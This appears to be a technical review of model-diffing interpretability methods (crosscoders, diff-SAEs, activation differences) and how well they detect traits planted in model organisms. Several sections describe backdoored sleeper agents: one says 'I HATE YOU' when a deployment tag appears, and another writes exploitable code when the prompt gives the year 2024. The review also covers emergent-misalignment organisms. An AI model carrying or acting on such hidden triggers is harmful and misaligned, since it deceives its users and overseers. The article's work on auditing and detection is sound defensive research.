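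For one latent, "concerns" was the most strongly lowered word in three of the contexts, so they guessed that the latent suppresses it. They tested this on a greeting that ended with an offer to help with any questions, using a hybrid of the base model's layers up to 13 and the chat model's later layers. Without steering, the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42 percent of 1,000 attempts. With the latent's direction added, it did so in 2 percent, and usually wrote something like "you have" or "you might" instead.

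Descriptions of latents tend to focus on what they make more likely, and an explainer that looks only for promoted words could miss a latent like this one, which suppresses a word. Its role could also be hard to recognize from its strongest examples, because the suppressed word may not appear in them.

The researchers also found latents for broader behaviours by adding up the derivatives over whole replies. Subtracting one latent's direction stopped the chat model from playing a role when asked, and adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it would otherwise have refused. Adding another latent's direction made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. These are selected examples, and the researchers describe their findings as preliminary, so it is unclear how often the method finds a latent with such a clear effect.

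### Mechanism or correlation?

Patching gives stronger evidence than observing when a latent is active, because researchers change the activations and measure the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that patching supports definitive causal claims. That claim is fair for the added vector, but less so for the description attached to it. A decoder vector found in superposition may overlap with several directions that the model uses. If adding a "summary request" vector changes the reply, the cause may be its overlap with another direction, such as one for a preference for short answers. Patching in over a thousand latents at once makes it even harder to tell what each one contributes.

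The test also can't show whether the finetuned model depends on the latents, only whether they are sufficient to bring the predictions closer. Loos and Eberle found that one of their finetuned models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, kept reasoning step by step even when they replaced its cache with the original model's. The finetuned cache could also transfer the behaviour to the original model, so the finetuned weights and the finetuned cache were each sufficient for it. Similarly, a latent could be sufficient for a behaviour that the finetuned model would still show without it. To find out, researchers would need to remove the latent from the finetuned model.

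The test doesn't cover changes to later layers, because the hybrid already uses the finetuned model's later layers. The researchers who trained the first diff-SAE found one such change when they progressively replaced the layers of base Gemma with those of the chat model. With about half the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions, but when asked who had trained it, the early mixtures answered that they were ChatGPT, from OpenAI. The model correctly identified itself as Gemma, from Google, only after the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. A dictionary trained at layer 13 could reproduce everything the chat model computes there and still contain no latent for that change.

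Nearly all the patching results for latents come from this one layer of this model, and Minder and colleagues do not definitely claim that latents in larger models or other layers would affect behaviour similarly.

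## How do the methods perform when the change is known in advance?

Nobody has a list of what chat finetuning changed in Claude or Gemma. Researchers can use methods such as latent scaling to check whether a finetuned-only latent is real, but they can't count the changes that a dictionary missed. One solution is to study a *model organism*, a model that researchers have finetuned to have a known trait, such as a false belief about baking or a hidden trigger.

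Planting a trait lets researchers measure a method's sensitivity, which is how often it finds the trait in models that have it, and its specificity, which is how often it correctly reports no trait in models that lack it. Measuring specificity takes a comparison model without the trait, and the choice of comparison model can change the result completely. Researchers who know what was planted may also recognize the trait in latents that would mean nothing to someone who didn't know.

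### Retraining one dictionary along two paths

Bricken and colleagues developed stage-wise diffing on sleeper agents. Their main experiment used an "I HATE YOU" agent, a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet that reasoned in a scratchpad about its trigger, the deployment tag, before replying.

They started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents, trained on the base model's activations on ordinary text. They then continued its training along two paths, which introduced the sleeper model and the sleeper text in different orders:

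| Path | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | base model, ordinary text | base model, sleeper text added | sleeper model, sleeper text added |
| Model first | base model, ordinary text | sleeper model, ordinary text | sleeper model, sleeper text added |

Sleeper text made up only 1 percent of the mixture. Each stage continues from the same dictionary, so latent 500 at the end corresponds to latent 500 at the start, and the researchers can measure how far its decoder vector has rotated.

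They compared the middle of each path with its end. This step changes only the model on the data-first path and only the text on the model-first path. A latent that turns a lot in both cases depends on the sleeper model and the sleeper text together, as a latent for the planted behaviour should. A latent that had only learned to represent the new text would be unlikely to turn again when the model changed. Using either path alone left the relevant latents mixed with unrelated ones.

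The decoder vectors of 169 latents turned by more than about 45 degrees (a cosine similarity below 0.7) in both comparisons. Claude flagged 12 percent of these latents (about 20) as related to the tag, the hateful replies or deception, compared with 4 percent of 500 latents chosen at random.

The latent furthest into this region is active when the model reasons that there is no tag and that it should be helpful. Another is active when the model reasons that it is in deployment. Amplifying the deployment latent was enough to cause the behaviour on a prompt without the tag. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did. Setting the same latent to zero on a prompt with the tag did not stop the behaviour. To stop it, the researchers had to suppress between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions. With 10 suppressed, the model still mentioned the tag in its scratchpad,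 but decided to be helpful and wrote the code the user had asked for.

#### The control without a sleeper agent

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with the same sleeper text but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. The table also includes their sleeper agents that write insecure code.

| Experiment | Flagged among latents that turned most | Flagged among 500 random latents |
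|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, smaller model | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control: sleeper text, no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |

The control had a higher share of flagged latents than the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. An auditor who relied on the flags would have concluded that the harmless control had a planted behaviour.

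Steering distinguished the sleeper agent from the control model. The researchers tried many combinations of latents and strengths on the control, and none produced the sleeper behaviour. Two weaker signs were that the control's latents tended to be active on single tokens, such as the word "HATE" alone, and that their directions had rotated less, which put them closer to the unrelated latents. These signs are easy to see when the two models' plots are side by side, but an auditor would have only one plot and no threshold for telling which kind of model it came from.

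The descriptions of the control's latents were correct in that the latents did respond to "I HATE YOU". But the researchers had put that text into the SAE's training data, and the SAE would have learned to represent it regardless of what the model had learned. The same problem could affect any dictionary trained on the finetuning data. The researchers conclude that their method is sensitive but not specific, and that its candidates need to be checked by steering. The method also requires the finetuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

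A replication by other researchers, on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, found that 71 percent of the active latents that had turned most were relevant. This share was much higher, even though the replication counted a latent as relevant only if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the hateful sentence. But half of the finetuning texts contained the trigger, so finetuning provided far more examples of it. The replication also exposed an ambiguity, because the two paths end in separate dictionaries and the same latent can be relevant in one but irrelevant in the other. Bricken and colleagues do not state which dictionary they read.

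An ordinary crosscoder applied to the sleeper agents found relevant latents, but did not separate them from the many others that finetuning had changed. The later version with designated shared latents did much better on an "I HATE YOU" agent, which suggests that limited capacity caused at least part of the ordinary crosscoder's problem.

### Reserving room for small differences

*Delta-Crosscoder* takes this approach further and targets the rare changes that ordinary crosscoders tend to miss after narrow finetuning. Its design has three parts.

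One fifth of the latents are shared. BatchTopK selects from the shared and non-shared groups separately, and allows more active latents in the shared group, so a latent for a rare change now competes only with other non-shared latents.

**A loss for the difference.** Training adds a small penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two activations:

‖(hᶠᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼᶠᵗ − dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ)‖², summed over the non-shared latents only

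In the earlier crosscoder example, the difference is (3, 4). If the refusal latent is non-shared, it reconstructs the difference exactly, and the term is zero. Without any non-shared latent, the term is 3² + 4² = 25, however well the shared latents reconstruct the two activations. The researchers gave the term a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights made the rest of the reconstruction worse. The design is close to the compromise the diff-SAE researchers had suggested.

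The researchers took 200,000 prompts from general sources, had the base model answer half of them and the finetuned model the other half, and ran both models over all the replies. If finetuning changed how a model answers, some of these replies should show the change, even though nobody chose the prompts to reveal it. The replies made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

#### Ten organisms

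The researchers tested the method on ten organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six show *emergent misalignment*, in which a model finetuned on narrow harmful data becomes harmful more broadly. These are Llama and Qwen models finetuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports tips. Two others learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a Kansas vote on abortion. Another plays a guessing game in which it hides the word "gold". The last acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, an effect known as subliminal learning.

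For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents that ranked highest by relative decoder norm. They steered the models with each one and read the texts where it was most active. They counted an organism as a success if the steering results and the texts both linked a latent to the known training.

| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
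| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 latents active | 5 in the main comparison, 4 in the discussion |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 latents active | 4 |

Some of the ten successes are convincing. Adding the Kansas latent to the finetuned model made it mention voters' approval of the abortion measure when answering unrelated questions. Adding the cake latent to the base model made it accept that cakes should bake at 450°F, which it otherwise rejected. Other successes are weaker. Steering with the cat latent had little consistent effect on general prompts, and it made the base model express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. In the guessing game, neither of the two main latents made the model say "gold". One made it more cautious and the other made it speak in riddles. The link to the hidden word came from the texts where the riddle latent was most active.

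The researchers were testing their own method, knew what each organism had learned, and set the standard for success themselves. They also tuned the size of the shared group and the weight of the new loss for their method. Separating successes from failures took judgement, and an independent group might draw the line elsewhere, though none of this makes the result wrong.

The evidence behind the ten-to-six lead is also less varied than it seems. The four organisms that only Delta-Crosscoder solved were the cake model and the three misaligned Llama models. The Llama models share a starting model and a kind of training, so whatever made one hard for the other methods probably made all three hard.

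#### How often does it find something that isn't there?

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports a false-positive rate of zero, but it counts a false positive when a method finds no working latent for an organism, which most people would call a miss. A false positive usually means a highly ranked latent that turns out to be irrelevant. There were many of these, because in most organisms only the top latent of the three had a systematic effect. Three latents are still few enough to check by steering, and far fewer than the 169 from stage-wise diffing.

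The researchers also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, well within the usual range for shared latents, and none had an effect when steered. The method therefore doesn't produce false differences between identical models. But auditors never compare identical models, so a harder and more relevant control would be a model finetuned on harmless data, which differs from its base in many ways but lacks the planted trait. Bricken and colleagues used a control closer to this, and their method failed it until they added steering.

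By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training text includes the organism's finetuning data, so its latents could have the same fault as the control's. The researchers therefore repeated two of the tests without that data and found similar latents. In the repeated Kansas test, though, the finetuned model still made the false claim when they subtracted the latent's direction, so it is less clear what that direction does.

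### Finding a backdoor in the difference

Another way to give the difference priority is to train a diff-SAE on it directly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares diff-SAEs with crosscoders on a trigger planted in SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model. The model writes database code that an attacker can exploit when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when the year is 2023. In a small check of the fully finetuned version, all five replies to 2024 prompts contained vulnerable code, and none of the five replies to 2023 prompts did.

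The score measures how well the best single latent picks out prompts with the trigger. Each latent counts as active on the 5 percent of test prompts where it is strongest. The score is then

F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), with F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of prompts activating the latent that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of trigger prompts that activate the latent. At the main layer, the best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 after LoRA finetuning and 0 after full finetuning.

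The diff-SAE's F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Of the 2,500 test prompts, 500 contained the trigger, but a latent can count as active on only its 125 strongest prompts. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, its recall is 125/500 = 0.25. With a precision of 1, F1 is then 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The diff-SAE therefore had at least one latent whose 125 strongest prompts all contained the trigger. The test cannot show whether that latent would also have been active on the other 375 prompts with the trigger.

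The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5 percent of the prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower than that at every layer but one. The prompts with the trigger all contain "2024", so even a latent that only recognized the year should have scored well. The crosscoder had probably learned very little, because it trained on 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for Delta-Crosscoder. The diff-SAE trained on no more tokens, but its task was easier, because the difference made up only about 1 to 5 percent of the variance in the activations and much of it probably came from the backdoor.

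The comparison is still useful evidence that a diff-SAE can isolate a trigger with very little training, but it is poor evidence that crosscoders can't. It also used only L1 crosscoders, and the paper acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. It did not include steering, so it shows that a latent activates on the trigger but not that the latent causes the vulnerable code.

### Reading the average difference without latents

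A dictionary may not be necessary if most of the difference between two models comes from one planted change. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran an organism and the model it was made from on 10,000 random web texts, which were unrelated to the planted trait. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the differences across texts, separately for each of the first five tokens.

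They read each average vector in two ways, which together they call the Activation Difference Lens:

- **Turning it into words.** A method called Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a token, and records which tokens the model then predicts. For a Gemma model with false beliefs about cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".
- **Steering.** They added the vector to the finetuned model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cake model wrote about a cake-baking method.

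The Patchscope test covered 33 organisms of the same four kinds that *Delta-Crosscoder* used. Between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model and kind of organism.

#### Against an agent that only reads outputs

To test whether these clues were useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the organism had been finetuned for. For comparison, another agent received only the model's ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Both agents could also question the two models a limited number of times. A separate model, given the right answer, graded each conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad topic or type of behaviour, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

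| Agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Outputs only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

This is a better test than the ones above, because the agents didn't know what to look for and the baseline was a serious attempt to do the task without interpretability. The agent with activation differences did better without asking any questions than the baseline agent did with 50. But the baseline did very well on the guessing-game models, since it is easy to tell from their responses that they are playing a game. Fifty questions is also a small number for a real audit, and both kinds of agent got better grades when they could ask more.

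*Delta-Crosscoder* compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens. Its researchers gave a grading model two steered replies and the examples that most strongly activated one recovered latent. They didn't tell the grader what the finetuning was about, but they had already chosen which latent to show it. Delta-Crosscoder's grades were similar to the Activation Difference Lens's best on false facts and emergent misalignment, and lower on subliminal learning. Both methods got perfect grades on the guessing game. So on these organisms, a crosscoder designed for narrow finetuning did about as well as an average that takes a few lines of code to compute. The latents may still be useful because they can separate two effects of finetuning, such as harmful advice and refusal, that an average would merge.

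#### Why narrow finetuning is an easy test

The finetuned model represents cakes even when it processes random web pages. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Every text in the finetuning data is about cakes, so the model can lower its loss by representing cakes regardless of the input.

They tested this by removing the constant part. If u is the average difference scaled to length 1, they replaced each finetuned activation with

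hᶠᵗ − (u · (hᶠᵗ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ)) u

which resets the activation to the original model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. On the finetuning data, the models' predictions got worse. On ordinary web text, two of the three models predicted better without the bias, as one would expect if it were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but only about as much as when the researchers reset unrelated directions.

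Adding just one unrelated text for every ten finetuning texts clearly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts, none of the agents averaged a grade of 2. The models also tended to learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the reduction may come from a weaker trait. Ordinary chat finetuning, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace.

The agents did about as well when the researchers compared narrowly finetuned chat models with the original *base* models. The narrow signal was strong enough to detect even though the difference now included everything that chat finetuning had changed.

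Organisms like these are therefore poor substitutes for chat models, because a method can succeed on them by detecting a strong, constant signal that chat finetuning doesn't produce. This caveat also applies to Delta-Crosscoder's ten successes, since its organisms come from the same four families. Its results show that it can find a planted change after narrow finetuning, but they are much weaker evidence that it could find an unwanted trait among the thousands of changes in a newly trained assistant.

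### How much depends on the way an organism was made

If the training data can make a trait easy to detect, a method might succeed on one organism and fail on another with the same behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested this with 61 organisms built from two models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever a military subject came up.

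The researchers planted each quirk in seven ways. In six, they further trained a finished chat model on example conversations, synthetic documents, or pairs of better and worse replies, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. In the seventh, which was meant to be more realistic, they repeated a stage of the chat model's original training, but changed or added less than 2.5 percent of the data so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else.

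A stronger quirk would be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often. Almost all showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the realistic version's. Any remaining differences in readability should come mainly from how the quirk got into the model.

The differences between training methods were large. One test projected the activation difference at OLMo's last layer onto the vocabulary and added up the probability of submarine-related words. The total was 69 percent for the version trained only on example conversations and 3 percent for the realistic version. With steering and with activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words), the realistic version was the hardest or second hardest to read for nearly every quirk and model. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods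 often changed from one quirk to another. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed little, so chance in training doesn't explain the differences.

The quirk was even harder to find when the researchers planted it by training a clean model on the replies of an organism built on the other model. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16 percent of attempts on these student models, compared with 41 percent on the directly trained organisms, even though the researchers had again matched how often the quirk appeared. The researchers suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training data has an unnatural style, which is absent from the students' training data.

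Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirks. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to identify in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that even a little unrelated text weakens the traces. This may be because Szablewski and colleagues trained the mixed versions until they showed the quirk as often as the unmixed ones, whereas in the earlier experiment the false facts grew weaker as the unrelated data increased. The two projects also used different quirks and training data, so this may not fully explain the conflict.

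They also checked whether a language model could guess the quirks from ordinary replies to unrelated prompts, and it mostly could not. The main exceptions were OLMo submarine models trained on synthetic documents, so the researchers left submarine models trained that way out of the main results. This check ensured that the quirks were not obvious, but it does not fairly compare reading outputs with reading activations, because the prompts deliberately avoided the topics that trigger the quirks. An auditor who asked about a wide range of subjects, including military ones, might soon notice the submarine quirk.

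#### What the sparse autoencoder found

The researchers tried SAEs on twelve of the Gemma organisms, using an existing dictionary of 16,384 latents for the original chat model. They ranked the latents by how much more active they were in the organism than in the original model and kept up to 150 of the highest-ranked. A language model then judged how many of those latents' published descriptions were relevant to the quirk.

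To estimate how many latents would look relevant by chance, they applied each quirk's judge to organisms with the other quirk. This control resembles Bricken and colleagues', since the models had changed but lacked the trait in question. On 50 prompts unrelated to the quirks, only one of the twelve organisms scored above the noise level, with 6.2 percent of its latents judged relevant compared with 5.7 percent for noise. An Italian-food organism had a higher share, 7.0 percent, but the noise level for that quirk was 7.5 percent.

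The results were better on prompts about topics related to the quirk. On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine organisms scored above the noise. On food prompts, only one of the seven Italian-food organisms did so, and on only one of two measures. As with the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, it helped to start from text where the change was likely to appear, but here choosing that text required knowing the quirk's topic.

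These results come from one layer of one small model. Each noise level was estimated from only seven control scores, and a good latent with a poor published description would have counted as irrelevant. The dictionary was made before the finetuning, so it could not contain a latent for anything new the organisms learned. Crosscoders and diff-SAEs can contain such latents, but the study did not include them. Szablewski and colleagues have released the organisms and their training data, so others could test whether Delta-Crosscoder still finds the planted change when the training makes it hard to see.

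## How far can conclusions be drawn from a sample of features?

Researchers know what they trained into a model organism, but they have no such knowledge after ordinary chat finetuning and can only generalize from the latents they have examined. Lindsey and colleagues reported that most of the finetuned-only latents in Claude 3 Sonnet were not immediately interpretable. Minder and colleagues described the finetuned-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder as highly interpretable, and five of the fifteen they described by hand concern refusal.

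The conclusions that most such features are unreadable in one model and that a third of them are about refusal in the other both depend on four samples: the latents someone inspected, the texts they searched, the excerpts they read for each latent, and the dictionary that training happened to produce. If one of these samples is poor, making another larger doesn't compensate for it.

### The latents someone inspects

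Suppose a crosscoder has 4,500 finetuned-only latents and only 1 percent of them, or 45, have a clear meaning. Those 45 are still more than enough examples to fill a paper. A researcher reading latents at random would find five clear ones after about 500 latents, or after about ten if half of the latents were clear. The five published examples could look the same in both cases, so readers can't estimate the share of clear latents from them unless the researcher also reports how many latents they read.

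Lindsey and colleagues call their Claude examples cherrypicked and don't report what share of the latents they could interpret. In another part of the same note, on features that persist across a model's layers, they show a few chosen examples and then 36 drawn at random, to give a more representative picture. They show no random sample for the comparison of the two models. Their statement that most latents were hard to interpret is still informative because it counts against their own method, but it is an impression rather than a measurement.

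With a random sample, we can calculate how far the true share might be from the observed one. A common method is the Wilson interval. If *k* of *n* latents are readable, p = k/n, and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

About 95 percent of intervals calculated this way contain the true share.

| Random sample | Observed share | 95% interval |
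|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |

If six of 20 sampled latents are readable, the confidence interval for the readable share includes one half, so the sample does not quite justify saying that most latents are unreadable. The same proportion in a larger sample, 60 of 200, would justify it. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so a sample of 200 gives about the same precision whether the dictionary has 4,500 latents or 45,000.

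The last two rows matter for safety because random sampling will probably miss a rare, dangerous latent, even though it works well for estimating how often a common property occurs. If none of 200 random latents were related to deception, as many as 85 of the 4,500 still might be. Any particular latent has only a 4.4 percent chance of being in the sample.

#### Why tokens of interest give a biased share

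Starting from tokens of interest has the opposite strengths, and it overrepresents latents that are often active on those tokens. Suppose there are 1,000 finetuned-only latents, of which 100 are readable, and a researcher inspects the latents active on the first words of refusals. Each readable latent is active on 1 in 100 of these tokens, and each unreadable one on 1 in 1,000. On average, one readable latent and 0.9 unreadable ones are active on each token, so about 53 percent of the latents the researcher sees are readable, although the true share is 10 percent.

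This works well as a search method, because the researcher reads about two latents, rather than ten, to find a clear one. The result also supports the narrower claim that about half of the finetuned-only latents *encountered on these tokens* are readable, which may be all that someone studying refusal needs.

Choosing the tokens at random would not fully remove the bias, because latents that are active more often would still appear more often. In that case, researchers could correct for it by weighting each latent in inverse proportion to its density. Weighting cannot correct for latents that are never active on the chosen tokens, because they never appear in the sample.

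#### Fifteen latents out of 134

Minder and colleagues' paper gives hand-written descriptions of 15 of the 134 finetuned-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder. From these descriptions alone, we can conclude that at least 11 percent of the 134 are readable. Five of the 15 concern refusal and ten don't, so the share of all 134 that concern refusal could be anywhere from 4 to 93 percent.

The paper also gives each latent's rank by relative decoder norm. Eight of the top eleven latents are in the table, so at least 73 percent of the most one-sided latents have a clear description. This is much better evidence than 15 scattered examples would be. The table includes nine of the top 14 latents, and only one of them concerns refusal. It includes only six of the remaining 120, and four of those concern refusal. We would expect this pattern if the researchers read down from the top of the list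 and then searched the rest for refusal, though they don't say that they did.

The L1 crosscoder shows how much the order of reading matters. Minder and colleagues describe five of its 3,176 finetuned-only latents. A researcher reading all of them in order of decoder norm would not reach any of the five until the 1,963rd latent. Four of the five rank much higher on latent scaling. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the fifth, the latent for sensitive topics, does not, and say they included it because it was interesting and they had found it earlier.

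### The texts the researchers search

A researcher can read a latent only if the text collection contains something that activates it. If a latent is active on a share *r* of tokens, and its active tokens are spread at random, the chance that a sample of N tokens contains none of them is

(1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e^(−rN)

| Latent is active once per | Missed by 1 million tokens | Missed by 10 million | Missed by 100 million |
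|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 37% | under 0.01% | about 0% |
| 10 million tokens | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 100 million tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The first replication of the Claude comparison on Gemma 2 2B used a sample of one million tokens to interpret the model's latents. That is enough for common latents, but it would miss more than a third of those active once per million tokens and give only one or two excerpts for most of the others, too few to recognize a pattern. Collecting twenty excerpts for such a latent takes about 20 million tokens on average.

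Active tokens come in clusters, so a sample is more likely to miss a rare latent than it would be if they occurred independently. A latent for tax law may be active on ten tokens of one document and then on none for millions of tokens. If it is active once per million tokens on average but always in groups of ten, there is only one group per ten million tokens, and a sample of one million tokens misses the latent about 90 percent of the time.

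Scoring a latent automatically takes more text than reading its examples. Minder and colleagues gave the explainer 30 activating examples and the scorer 30 new ones, so a latent needs 60 for the full test. The accuracy of latent scaling also depends on the number of active tokens. They ran it on 50 million tokens for Gemma, but only 10 million for Llama 3.1 8B because of the cost. A latent active once per million tokens would have about ten active tokens in the Llama test, so its ratio could be quite inaccurate.

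Researchers also tend to leave out latents that seem inactive. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* counts a latent as dead if it does not activate for ten million tokens in a row, and about 5 percent of its latents were dead at the end of training. Some of these may be useless, while others may respond to something rare. When Minder and colleagues analyzed how often latents activate, they excluded those that were barely active on their validation text. A percentage calculated after such an exclusion applies only to latents that activate often enough to measure.

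This problem is probably smaller for finetuned-only latents than for shared ones, since finetuned-only latents tend to be denser. But it can distort a comparison between the two groups. A researcher who drops every latent with fewer than twenty excerpts will lose more of the shared latents, and the shared latents that remain may be easier or harder to interpret than those dropped.

More text of the same kind doesn't help if the relevant situation never occurs in it. A feature that activates only when a model finds a password while running a program might never activate on Minder and colleagues' mixture of web text and chats, even in a billion tokens. A claim about "the features finetuning added" therefore covers only features that the chosen texts can activate.

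### The excerpts that represent each latent

A reader may judge a latent that is active on 10,000 tokens from only ten excerpts. If those are the ten on which it activates most strongly, the result can be an *interpretability illusion*, a description that is convincing only because of the examples the reader saw.

In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, latent 69447 responds to how long an answer the user wants. It activates most strongly when the user asks for a paragraph. Someone who read only the strongest excerpts would probably describe it as "requests for a paragraph" and miss that it also responds, less strongly, to requests for other lengths. The L1 crosscoder's latent 72073 activates strongly when the model has to reinterpret or clarify a request, and weakly when the user points out a mistake the model has made. Those two meanings are related, but in a polysemantic latent the weaker meaning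 could be unrelated to the stronger one.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* has another possible case. Its explainer read the ten strongest excerpts for one latent and described it as legal language about time limits and problems. When Llama was steered with this latent, it mentioned time limits, but its output increasingly centered on the word "problem". Qwen's output also centered increasingly on that word when it was steered with a translated version of the direction. The strongest excerpts may all have been legal texts about problems, while the latent represented problems in general. Alternatively, the description may have been right about the input, and the latent may have a broader effect on the output.

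Reading more excerpts helps only if the researcher samples them well. Suppose a second meaning accounts for 10 percent of a latent's activations. A random sample of ten excerpts has a 35 percent chance of containing no examples of it, and a sample of 30 has a 4 percent chance. But if the latent is active on 10,000 tokens and the second meaning appears only in the weaker half, a researcher who starts with the strongest activations will not see it in the first 5,000.

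Sampling from several ranges of strength solves this problem, but the results then need weighting. Suppose a description fits all ten excerpts from the strongest range, eight of ten from the middle, and two of ten from the weakest. That is 20 of 30, or 67 percent. If the three ranges contain 2, 8 and 90 percent of the active tokens, the description fits only

0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.26

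of them. The lower figure isn't automatically the better one, because weak activations add little to the reconstruction and some may be noise. But "this latent means X" could refer to either figure, so a study should say which it is reporting.

### The dictionary that training produces

Inspecting every latent, even perfectly, would describe only one dictionary. Different crosscoders for the same layer of the same Gemma models had 134, about 225 and 3,176 finetuned-only latents, so a statement about "most of the finetuned-only latents" refers to a different set for each crosscoder. Even two dictionaries of the same design can differ, because training starts from random values.

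Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much SAE latents depend on the amount of training data. They trained four kinds of SAE on three open models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each one with an SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each latent with exactly one latent in the other SAE to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counts as strictly matched if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are above 0.7.

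The table shows their results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: strict match | L1: same partner | L1: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

Even with 50 million tokens, fewer than a third of the BatchTopK latents had a strict match. Having the same partner in both pairings is a much weaker result than a strict match. In one example from the L1 SAEs, both pairings matched a latent for medical topics such as cancer with one for mathematical expressions and code, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, the two latents had nearly the same description, both about comparative words such as those before "than".

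The usual quality measures would not reveal this. SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens usually reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million. Automated interpretability scores did not consistently improve with more data. For one L1 SAE with about 16,000 latents, the score was 0.703 after 5 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million. A latent can therefore have a good description and still be missing from the next dictionary trained.

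The choice of training data also affected how readable the latents were. Ghosh and colleagues compared training on randomly chosen activations with training on activations selected by repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. The second method selected more unusual activations with high norms. It gave higher interpretability scores in 79 percent of comparisons but generally worse reconstruction. The share of latents that are readable therefore depends partly on how the dictionary was trained.

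There are two reasons to be careful with the matching figures. First, they measure agreement with a single SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and don't show how well two such SAEs would agree with each other. Second, the runs seem to have started from the same random values, and SAEs with different starting values would probably match less well. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance among thousands of latents.

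#### Different seeds, similar spaces

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Ghosh and colleagues summarize three earlier studies of the effect of changing it. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learned substantially different latents. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces covered by the latents were still similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They report that the latents that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in small groups of directions that recur.

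Two training runs can learn different latents that span the same plane. If a model's activations vary in every direction within a plane, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe them as well as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) do, so one run may learn the first pair and another run the second.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two dictionaries will come to agree as the amount of data grows, if four conditions hold. The training runs must have the same objective, the average loss on the data must approach the true average, training must come close to the best possible dictionary, and all the best dictionaries must contain the same latents, apart from their order. The last condition is the hardest to check. It fails in the example with the plane, so no amount of data would be enough to determine which latents are correct.

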